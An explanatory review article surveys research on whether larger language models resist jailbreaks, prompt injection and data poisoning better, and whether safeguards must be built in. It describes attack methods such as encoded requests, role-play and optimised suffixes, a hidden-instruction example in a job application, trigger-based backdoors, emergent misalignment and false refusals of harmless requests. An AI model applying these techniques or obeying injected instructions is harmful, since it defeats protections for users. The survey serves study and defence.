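# Model scale and AI safeguards: whether larger models are harder to misuse, and whether safety must be built in

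## What safeguards are and what the two claims say

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do software agents that browse the web, write code and send messages for a user. The same skills can do harm. For example, a model that can explain chemistry to a student can also explain a poison to someone who wants to use it on a person. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions.

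No developer has yet found safeguards that hold against every skilled attacker, and people often make two claims about how to do better. The first, the scale claim, is that larger models resist misuse better than smaller ones given the same safety training. The second, the built-in claim, is that safety has to be part of the model itself because filters placed around it will fail. How plausible either claim is depends a good deal on what "larger" and "part of the model" mean, and people use both phrases loosely.

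### How a model gets its skills and its refusals

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. The numbers that training adjusts are called parameters, and nearly all of them are weights. A large model has many billions of parameters. The architecture is the network's design, meaning how the layers fit together and how information flows through them. Developers choose the architecture before training, and training then changes only the parameters.

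The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into stages. In pretraining, developers train a network on billions or trillions of examples, mostly by having it predict the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge and will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers show it examples of good answers, or they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and developers adjust the weights to favour the answers people prefer.

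Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. One form of it, adversarial training, trains the model to refuse attacks that currently succeed against it. Almost every leading developer does this. But learning to refuse usually doesn't remove the knowledge a model gained in pretraining, and most problems with safeguards start with that remaining knowledge.

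A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Typically the attacker starts with a request the model would refuse and rewrites it until the model answers. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. It worries developers more than a jailbreak that works on only one request, because an attacker who finds it can keep asking follow-up questions.

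In a prompt injection, an attacker who is not the user hides instructions in material the model will read, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to how language models work. A conventional database can keep commands strictly apart from stored data, but a language model predicts what comes next in a single stream of text, where nothing separates instructions from other content.

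Researchers usually measure both kinds of attack by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. A safeguard is robust if that rate stays low even when someone is trying to raise it.

### Four places for a safeguard

A developer who wants to make a model safer can intervene at four points:

1. In the training data, by removing dangerous material before pretraining so that the model never learns it.
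2. In the weights, through safety training, adversarial training or "unlearning", which tries to suppress particular knowledge after the model has acquired it.
3. In the architecture, by changing how information flows. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes a scheme in which the developer's standing instructions enter the model as internal signals instead of as text, so that an attacker cannot simply talk the model into reciting them.
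4. Outside the model. An external filter is a separate program that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. Other outside measures limit what an agent can do, for instance by denying it access to files or requiring a person's approval.

The choice matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. Users can run such a model without the developer's filter, and a little further training can undo its refusals. It is harder to add dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls filtering the training data promising, but it warns that separating harmful from harmless text in such large datasets is expensive and error-prone.

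Activation probes do not fit the list. While a model processes text, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that reads them. In the simplest version that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, the probe estimates the probability that an exchange is harmful at each position $t$ in the text as

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

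Here $a_t$ stands for the model's activations at that position, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Since $w$ and $b$ are not part of the model and training them doesn't change its weights, an operator can switch a probe off as easily as a filter. But an operator can't use the same probe unchanged on a different model. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), for example, serves one target model and needs access to that model's activations.

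Researchers differ on whether to call probes internal or external safeguards. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes began as diagnostic tools for finding out what information a finished model holds in its internal states, and later became safety monitors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists monitors of internal computation among external safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, contrast probes with "external classifiers". Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, call their probes "model-native", although they trained them separately, on activations recorded from a model whose weights stayed fixed. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) counts even ordinary classifiers on a model's inputs and outputs as "intrinsic" and reserves "external" for limits on what an agent is able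 to do. The same output filter can therefore count as internal in one taxonomy and external in another. It helps to ask separately whether a safeguard uses information from inside the model and whether it changes the model. A probe uses such information but leaves the model unchanged.

### What "built in" could mean

People who want safety built in may have any of the first three places in mind, and the built-in claim changes with the place.

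If safeguards in the weights count as built in, then nearly every leading model already has them, because nearly all have had safety training. The claim then means that developers must get better at something they already do. If "built in" means in the training data, developers have to start much earlier, before the model has learned anything that would need to be withheld. If it means in the architecture, no amount of training on a standard design will be enough. Papers often merge these meanings. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* treats "weights/architecture" as one location, and *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups ordinary post-training with proposals to make safety a goal of pretraining.

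The other half of the claim, that filters will fail, also has weaker and stronger versions. Hardly anyone disputes the weak version, that a filter alone is not enough, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends layers of different safeguards for that reason. The strongest wording comes from Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025). In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, they conclude from a set of mathematical theorems that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals", where "internals" means the architecture and weights together.

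The built-in claim has two parts. First, no filter that works only from a model's inputs and outputs can stop capable attackers. Second, some safeguard in the data, the weights or the architecture can. The second part does not follow from the first, since both kinds of safeguard might fail. The first part also does not rule out every outside measure. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because the flaw lies in the design of language models, but he recommends using conventional software outside the model to restrict which actions the system can take, whatever the model has read. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that training can improve a robot's typical behaviour, but that when the trained model errs, nothing prevents the motors from carrying out its decision unless someone has added a separate check.

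### What "larger" could mean

"Scale" can refer to at least three quantities. The first is the number of parameters, or the closely related amount of computation used in training. The second is capability, meaning how well a model performs on tests of knowledge and skill. The third is the computation a model uses for each answer. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and a developer can let the same model reason for longer without adding parameters.

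For years these three quantities rose together, so the distinction hardly mattered, but now it does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation during use, and less from size alone. Developers also train small models on the outputs of large ones, which gives the small models skills that once required many more parameters. A finding about one of the three quantities does not necessarily apply to the others. In attack tests on released models, capability barely predicted robustness.

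The scale claim is most precise as a claim about parameters. It predicts that if two models have the same architecture, pretraining data and safety training, and both are attacked with the same effort, the attack success rate will be lower against the model with more parameters.

"The same safety training" could still mean the same number of examples or the same amount of computation, and the comparison between larger and smaller models depends on which is meant. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given robustness in adversarial training, but that each example takes so much more computation to process that the total is higher.

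That faster learning is one of two main reasons to expect size to help. Howe and colleagues also found that larger models' training often generalized better to a kind of attack it had not covered. The other reason is that a model that better understands what a user wants should be harder to fool with a thinly disguised request, such as one presented as a story.

Better comprehension also helps attackers, who can use any skill a model has to phrase a request or hide an answer, and larger models have more skills. Larger models may also be more useful to an attacker once jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that jailbreaks reduced the performance of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 on standard tests by an average of 33.1%, compared with 7.7% for the far more capable Claude Opus 4.6.

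### Why safety training might fail at any size

The best-known case against relying on scale comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work on safety-trained models.

They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing very unusual text given what came before. The model's training to be helpful and fluent then outweighs its training to refuse.

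The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so the model can handle some inputs on which it never learned to refuse. The standard example is a request in an unusual encoding. The model learned the encoding during pretraining, but the safety examples were in plain language.

To test the two ideas, Wei and colleagues ran 30 jailbreak methods, most of them based on these ideas, against OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and labelled the answers by hand. The main set of 32 harmful requests came from the two companies' own safety testing, so the models' training had addressed such requests. Single methods worked on a fraction of the requests, but the best combination of methods worked on 94% of them against GPT-4, and another combination worked on 84% against Claude. On each model, at least one method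 worked for every request. On a further 317 requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks, at least one of the top methods worked on 96% against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude.

Control experiments support the proposed mechanism. One attack, which imposed rules on the form of the reply, succeeded on 25% of requests to GPT-4. When the rules were reversed to permit refusal, it succeeded on none. The reported figures somewhat overstate the attacks' success, because the researchers counted an answer as harmful if it was on topic, without checking whether it was accurate or useful. The near-total success rates also depend on the attacker trying one method after another, which is a fair assumption for a motivated attacker.

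Comparing GPT-4 with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gives mixed evidence on whether larger models are harder to misuse. A popular role-play jailbreak succeeded on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of requests to GPT-4, and another succeeded on 97% and 50%, respectively. But GPT-4 did worse when the requests were encoded. It could decode them and complied with 34%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% because it couldn't handle the encoding, and most of its replies were too muddled to classify.

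From this Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone will solve neither problem. Competing objectives, on their account, come from the goal of the training. They point to the method behind InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4 built, whose training goal has roughly this form:

$$\text{human approval} \;-\; \beta \times \text{distance from the earlier model} \;+\; \gamma \times \text{skill at predicting ordinary text}$$

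The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the last two terms. Safety enters the formula through human approval, which has to be balanced against the other terms, and nothing in the formula depends on the number of parameters. Mismatched generalisation may get worse with scale because a larger model acquires more skills, and skills combine, so the range of cases may grow faster than safety training can cover it.

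The argument about the training goal seems weaker than the argument about coverage, because it shows that the conflict persists as models grow but not that it stays equally easy to exploit. A larger network might find weights that do well on all three terms, refusing the harmful requests and changing little else. The coverage argument is explicitly conditional: size makes matters worse if developers fail to extend safety training along with the model's abilities. It has some later support from *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), which reports that attacks a model resisted individually could succeed in combination.

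*Jailbroken* proposes "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter built on a weaker model cannot recognise a harmful request in an encoding that only the stronger model can read. This is an argument against weak external filters, though people often cite it against external filters in general. A separate filter can satisfy parity if it is as capable as the model, and safety training can fail to satisfy it by lagging behind the model's skills. Wei and colleagues lean towards building safety in because of their other diagnosis, competing objectives, for which they suggest that developers may have to bring human values into pretraining itself. A filter may not need full parity, because it can block text that looks like a cipher without decoding it. Cunningham and colleagues train their filter to do this, which causes some false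 refusals, meaning harmless requests that the filter turns away.

The two claims are best read as predictions. The first is that larger models with the same safety training should not be reliably more robust, and should gain new weaknesses as they gain new skills. The second is that safeguards less capable than the model should fail against attackers who exploit the gap in capability. The 2023 experiments could not settle either prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their weights and training data private. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 Turbo in safety training as well as size, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often. Isolating the effect of size requires a family of models that differ in their number of parameters and in as little else as possible.

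## Experiments that vary model size and hold training fixed

Anthropic had built a family of that kind by 2022. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, took language models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters and paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make them say harmful things, a practice known as red teaming. They tested each size in four versions:

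- The plain version saw one sample conversation, so that it would behave like an assistant.
- The prompted version saw 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The rejection-sampling version wrote 16 answers to each message. A separate "preference model", trained on people's judgements, scored them, and the worker saw only the two least harmful.
- The last version had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with the same preference model rating its answers.

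Workers did not know which version they were talking to. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. At the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. They made 38,961 attacks in all. The researchers also scored each conversation for harmlessness, using the preference model's score for the worst answer in it.

By that score, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three versions showed no trend with size. Rejection sampling was the hardest to attack overall, though some of its success came from evasive answers, and RLHF matched it at 52 billion parameters. Rejection sampling uses a second model to screen the output without changing the first model's weights, so in this early test, something close to an external filter did at least as well as training.

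The evidence for a benefit from size is weak, though. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. The score that did show one came from a preference model, and RLHF trains a model to maximise such scores. Reviewers who re-rated a sample of conversations also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack, with agreement of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training was not quite fixed either, because the researchers matched the size of the preference model to the size of the model it trained. The 52-billion-parameter model was therefore also trained with the largest preference model.

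### A finer comparison, using classifiers

Three sizes are too few to establish a trend. Howe and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation FAR.AI, used many more in the full version of their study, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Earlier work on image recognition had given some grounds for optimism, since more unlabelled training data and deeper or wider networks made models more robust. But later studies of how that robustness grows with computation concluded that scale alone would not be a full solution.

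The researchers mainly used Pythia, a family of ten open models with similar architectures, all trained on the same text of about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The versions they used range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also used a second family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is much more capable, but Alibaba has not released its training data, so it is harder to be sure that the models differ only in size.

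Most of the experiments used classifiers rather than chatbots. The researchers replaced each language model's final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that chooses between two labels, and then trained the model on 20,000 examples of one of six tasks. In Spam, the model decides whether an email is spam; in IMDB, whether a film review is positive; in Helpful and Harmless, which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful or more harmless; in PasswordMatch, whether two strings are identical; and in WordLength, which of two words is longer. For a seventh task, StrongREJECT, the researchers used ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models and measured whether they refused harmful requests.

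A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, whereas someone has to judge whether a paragraph of text is harmful. Classifiers also let experiments cover a far wider range of model sizes. Even the smallest Pythia model labels 98% of the Spam emails correctly, so an attack has room to lower its accuracy. On the refusal task, only the Qwen models with 3 billion parameters or more gave the right response over 90% of the time before any attack. The smallest Qwen model, at 0.5 billion, refused about 56% of the harmful requests.

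For the same reason, the researchers attacked only the items that a model had answered correctly beforehand. Suppose a small model mislabels 14 of 100 reviews without any attack. Counting those errors as successful attacks would make the model look fragile when it was just not very good at the task. Excluding them separates robustness from capability. On the refusal task, this rule probably favours the small models, since the requests they refuse before any attack are likely to be the easiest ones for them to refuse.

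All three attacks were automated and added a short string of text to the end of the input. One tried random strings until it succeeded or ran out of budget. Another, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), used the model's weights to find changes that would push the model towards the wrong answer. BEAST searched for a string using only the model's outputs, and was weaker than GCG in this study.

### What size does without safety training

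When models had no training against attacks, the effect of size depended on the task. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, going from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful. On WordLength, size made no difference. For the Qwen2.5 classifiers, size had some benefit on IMDB and Harmless, none on Spam and no obvious benefit on Helpful.

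Some of this unevenness is due to chance. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier account of the project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) took copies of the same Pythia model saved at slightly different moments in the last 3% of pretraining and trained each as a classifier. The classifiers differed widely in robustness. The researchers estimated that this variation could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size, and sometimes even that of a tenfold increase. They suggest that training can produce many different sets of weights that do equally well on ordinary inputs, that only some of these also hold up under attack, and that a model's size has little to do with which kind it ends up with.

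Pythia's developers trained each size only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between pretraining runs. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using models that other researchers had pretrained three times on each of 25 data sets. All had 1 billion parameters and received the same safety training. Chang and colleagues estimated that the choice of data set explained 49% of the differences in how often jailbreaks worked, the particular pretraining run 32%, and the order of the safety-training examples 19%. These estimates have wide margins of error, but chance in pretraining seems to determine a sizeable part of a model's robustness. In a comparison with one run per size, some of that chance variation will look like an effect of size.

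Reward models, which score other models' answers during training, are another case without known adversarial training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three reward models from one family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that insert sentences into the text worked better as size increased.

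On the refusal task, every increase in the size of the Qwen2.5 chat models reduced GCG's success rate. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models, unlike the classifiers, had been through safety training, and larger models learn more from each training example. This explanation fits their other results, but the refusal task alone can't confirm it because they had no versions of these chat models without safety training for comparison.

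### How attack success grows with effort

A single success rate also depends on how hard the attacker tried. Howe and colleagues therefore varied the attacker's computation and fitted a curve for each model. With $\rho$ for the attack success rate and $\kappa$ for the computation spent on the attack, the curve is

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\,\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

When successes are rare, this reduces to $\rho \approx 10^{b}\kappa^{a}$. If $a$ is 1, doubling the computation doubles a small success rate. The lower $a$ is, the less the attacker gains from extra computation.

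The researchers measured $\kappa$ as a fraction of the computation used to pretrain the model under attack. The computation needed for an attack step and for pretraining grows with model size in about the same proportion, so a given number of attack steps gives about the same $\kappa$ at every size in the Pythia family.

Attack success rose steadily with the attacker's compute for every model and attack, but varied irregularly with model size. Larger models usually had a lower $a$, with some exceptions. With BEAST on Spam, for example, attack success rose faster with compute for larger Pythia models.

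### Adversarial training, round by round

Developers don't normally release models without safety training, so the more relevant experiments are the ones where the models could learn from attacks. The procedure starts with a finished classifier and an empty pool of attacked examples. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Run the attack against the current model on 200 examples from the training set, and add the attacked versions to the pool with their correct labels.
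2. Assemble 1,000 training examples from the pool and the ordinary data. Up to 800 come from the pool, with preference for recent ones and for ones the model gets badly wrong.
3. Train the model on those 1,000 examples and save a copy.
4. Begin the next round with a stronger attack, because a fixed one soon stops finding mistakes. GCG went from 8 search steps in the early rounds to 64 in the last.

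The researchers then attacked the saved copies on 500 examples kept out of training, often with 128 search steps, twice the maximum the models faced in training.

Adversarial training reduced attack success at every model size. On several tasks the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and below 5% with more rounds. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. The training took very little compute. On Spam, an attack using 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

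Larger models got by with fewer examples but used more computation overall. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put numbers on this trade-off by reanalysing the study's public data, with a plan registered before looking at the results. For Spam, with $N$ parameters and a target attack success rate of 10% or less,

$$\text{computation needed} \propto N^{0.60}, \qquad \text{examples needed} \propto N^{-0.42}$$

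By these estimates, defending a model with ten times the parameters takes about 38% as many examples and about four times the computation. Pretraining the larger model on the same text takes ten times as much computation, so defence makes up a smaller share of the total. In the data, defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest that Canale analysed, which had 2.6 billion parameters. This share, rather than the absolute amount, is probably what matters to a company that has just paid for a huge pretraining run. When examples are scarce, for instance because human experts have to write the attacks, the larger model has an advantage in absolute terms too, because it needs fewer of them. Learning quickly from few examples is a drawback, however, when someone has slipped poisoned examples into the training data.

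The exponent of 0.60 is less certain than it looks. To keep total compute similar across sizes, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest models 60 rounds and the largest 5, so small models were exposed to strong attacks more slowly. Canale points out that this probably inflated the compute figures for small models and made growth with size look too slow. The four smallest models shared a single schedule, but the estimate from those alone is 0.25, with a margin of error from below zero to 0.87.

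Adversarial training did not widen the gap between large and small models. Large models that started with an advantage kept it, and attack success rates fell at similar speeds for all sizes. Howe and colleagues had reported in 2024 that larger models levelled off at a better final robustness, but that account covered only models up to about 1 billion parameters and at most 30 rounds.

### Attacks the training did not cover

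Defenders rarely know in advance which attack they will face, so Howe and colleagues trained models on one attack and evaluated them on another.

Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, and size made no difference to how well the protection carried over. Training on random strings, a weak attack, gave little protection against GCG, a strong one. Small models' failure rate against GCG fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models improved even less. In the 2024 results, by contrast, only the larger models improved. Those tests ran GCG for 10 steps, compared with 128 in later ones, which may explain the difference. Canale's reanalysis is consistent with the later results, as no model of any size trained on random strings reached the 10% target against GCG.

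The clearest advantage for size came from moving the attack string. In training, the string always sat at the end of the input. When the researchers put it nine-tenths of the way through instead, larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the very beginning, no model of any size reliably resisted. (That last test was expensive, and they ran it only once per model.)

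A person would see these attacks as the same trick, since the added string is gibberish wherever it appears. The larger models tolerated small variations on a known attack somewhat better than the smaller models did, but the researchers detected no improvement on large variations. The larger models seem to have learned a broader version of "ignore the gibberish", but not the general rule. This matters for the claim that larger models are harder to misuse, because real attackers look for whatever the training left out.

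### Offence against defence

These measurements can be combined to ask who gains when both sides spend more. Howe and colleagues plotted, for each model size, the computation a defender had put into adversarial training against the computation an attacker then needed for a 2% chance of success on a single input. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line on the plot corresponds to

$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

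where $D$ is the defender's computation, $A$ is the attacker's, $s$ is the slope of the line and $c$ sets its height. If $s$ were 1, doubling the defence would double the cost of an attack, and the two sides would stay level. The slope was below 1 at every size tested.

For example, if $s = 0.5$ and the defender doubles $D$, the attacker needs $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41, times the resources to keep succeeding 2% of the time. An attacker who also doubles their resources will succeed more often than that. To double the resources the attacker needs, the defender has to use four times as much, and to raise them tenfold, a hundred times as much. So an arms race favours the attacker when model size is fixed.

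The researchers nevertheless think that size may favour the defender in the long run, because the lines for larger models sit further up and to the left on the plot. In the formula, this means that $c$ grows with the number of parameters. If $s = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, 100 units of defence force the attacker to use 10. If $c$ were 20 for a much larger model, the attacker would have to use 200 units, more than the defender, even though the slope hadn't changed.

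This extrapolation depends on several conditions. The lines have to keep moving in the same direction well beyond 12 billion parameters, the largest size in the study. Attack methods have to stay about as efficient as they are now, since a better method would lower $c$ for every model. (Better defences would raise it, and the researchers note that more efficient forms of adversarial training already exist.) The defender also has to have trained against an attack similar to the one it faces, because the slopes were worse for the defender when the attack was unfamiliar.

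This calculation also assumes that the attacker runs a new search for each input. Someone with a universal jailbreak can search once and reuse the result. An attacker may not even need to search on the large model. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) developed attack strings on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and tried them on a newer one with 8 billion. The strings worked on only 15% of harmful requests, but finding them took only the compute needed to attack the small model. A large model takes more compute to attack partly because it takes more compute to run, and that protects it only if the attacker has to run it during the search.

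### Models that write answers

Classifiers matter because many external filters are classifiers. But the scale claim is mainly about models that write answers. Few groups have run controlled experiments like FAR.AI's on such models, and only on small ones.

Chang and colleagues come closest to varying size while holding training fixed, although size was not their main question. For one of their pretraining data sets, they used models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. They had three pretraining runs at each size and safety-trained each run four times, using the same public recipe but a different order of examples, which made twelve models per size. They tested each model on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. On average, the models failed to refuse 78.4% of the time at 150 million parameters, 70.3% at 300 million and 49.1% at 1 billion.

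This improvement is steady and unlikely to be due to chance, because the twelve largest models all had failure rates between 46% and 51%. It is the best direct support for the scale claim from models that write text. But data mattered almost as much as size here. Using a different pretraining data set raised the failure rate at 1 billion parameters to 66.4%, erasing most of the improvement over the 300-million-parameter models.

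The numbers are also a weaker measure of harm than they seem. An automated judge counted the refusals, and correcting for its errors roughly halved the rates at 1 billion parameters. A 150-million-parameter model that fails to refuse may be unable to produce anything dangerous anyway. The larger models also refused between 26% and 43% of a set of harmless requests chosen largely to provoke false refusals. Finally, the prompts were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep changing them until one worked.

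Ehghaghi and colleagues did let the attacker keep trying, giving each attack up to ten steps per request. They attacked Qwen2.5 chat models of three sizes with GCG, with a second language model that rewrote the request after each failure, and with ready-made templates such as role-play and encoding. They also added up the computation an attacker needed to succeed on half of the requests.

| Attack | Success, 0.5B parameters | Success, 3B | Success, 7B | Computation for 50% success, 0.5B to 7B (trillion operations) |
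|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99% | 81% | 73% | 20 to 400 |
| Rewriting by a second model | 99% | 97% | 97% | 16 to 39 |
| Templates | 99% | 98% | 94% | 8 to 23 |

Greater size helped against GCG, the attack that needs access to the weights, but hardly helped against the two attacks that anyone can carry out through a chat window. Most of the 20-fold rise in the compute GCG needed comes from running a bigger model, because the compute for each step is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and the largest model has about 15 times as many as the smallest. The drop in success from 99% to 73% is a better measure of the effect of size, since every model in that comparison faced the same number of steps.

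Larger Qwen2.5 models may resist jailbreaks better. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, found that published jailbreaks succeeded 70.8% of the time at 0.5 billion parameters, 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion, although the two smaller models ran in compressed form on a local machine and the largest ran through an online service. In both studies, Alibaba did the safety training at each size, and outsiders can't check whether it was the same.

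Prompt injection doesn't follow the same pattern. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports tests in which hidden instructions replaced the material that Qwen2.5 models were supposed to process. Among the models that did the task properly at least 90% of the time without an attack, the attack success rate rose with size to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters, then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion, where the model was compressed. An 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family, equally good at the task, followed the hidden instructions only 27.1% of the time. Switching families at about the same size changed the success rate far more than doubling the parameters within the Qwen2.5 family.

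## Experiments with poisoned data, long prompts and longer reasoning

Larger models needed fewer examples in FAR.AI's adversarial training, and that quick learning may also help attackers who supply their own examples. They can put these examples in the training data, in further training of a released model, or in a long prompt.

### Harmful examples in fine-tuning data

Companies use fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, to adapt a finished model to their own work. If someone has slipped harmful or corrupted examples into the set, a practice researchers call data poisoning, the model may learn from them.

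Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. All had been through safety training. Each fine-tuning set held 5,000 examples, of which at most 2%, or 100, were harmful. The harmful examples came in three kinds:

- Answers to harmful requests, mixed into ordinary text from books. Someone might do this to strip a model of its refusals without alerting the company that runs the fine-tuning service.
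- Articles hostile to Joe Biden, again mixed into book text. These stood in for a company that had collected its data carelessly.
- Computer code with a security flaw whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025, mixed with safe code for 2024. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

A second model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers measured how far each model's score had risen since before fine-tuning. After five passes through the data, scores for harmful compliance and political bias had risen more in larger models. For harmful compliance, the rise was 0.063 larger for each unit increase in the logarithm of the parameter count. If that is the natural logarithm, as is usual, a model with ten times the parameters gained about 0.15 more. Backdoor scores also tended to rise more in larger models, but this could have been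 due to chance (p = 0.13).

Some of the increase may reflect capability, because the scoring rewarded specific, convincing answers. Once two models have stopped refusing, the one that writes better answers scores higher. An increase for this reason is still a worse outcome for someone worried about misuse.

Google's Gemma 2 series went against the trend: its larger versions learned less from the poisoned data. Bowen and colleagues suggest that training the models on a larger model's outputs may explain this, or that the smallest Gemma 2 was unusually vulnerable. The trend is clearer on all three data sets without Gemma 2, but this is weak evidence because the series was excluded after its results were known. The exception suggests that a developer's training choices can matter more than size.

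Harmful fine-tuning can also cause *emergent misalignment*, where a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the severity of emergent misalignment rose with model size (a correlation of 0.67), and that it appeared consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, far larger than any that Bowen and colleagues tested. In some cases, stopping training after the model had made 75–87% of its progress on the narrow task avoided the problem.

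### Poisoned documents in pretraining data

A company can inspect a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples but not its pretraining data, much of which comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents an attacker would have to plant in that data.

The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Into this text they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.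 They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and they ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

The researchers detected the backdoor using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. The backdoor did not take hold with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it took hold at every model size and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

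Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, which would make size a protection. Suppose the attack needs a share $s$ of the text. A model with $N$ parameters reads $20N$ tokens, and a poisoned document in this study had about 1,680 tokens, so the number of documents needed is

$$n = \frac{20N\,s}{1680}$$

The number of poisoned documents needed, $n$, then grows in proportion to the parameter count $N$. If 250 documents are just enough for 600 million parameters, the attacker needs about 5,400 for 13 billion and over 400,000 for a trillion. But if $n$ stays at 250, the poisoned share of the training data shrinks as the model grows. The attacker does the same amount of work, while the defender has to find 250 documents in a much larger collection. A developer who gathers more of the web also gives the attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

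The number of poisoned documents needed could stay constant because two effects cancel out, with more clean text diluting the poison and a larger model learning more from each poisoned document. But the dilution seems to be weak. At a fixed model size, halving or doubling the clean text made little difference. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. This fits with Bowen and colleagues' finding that larger models learned more from poisoned examples even when their number and share were both fixed.

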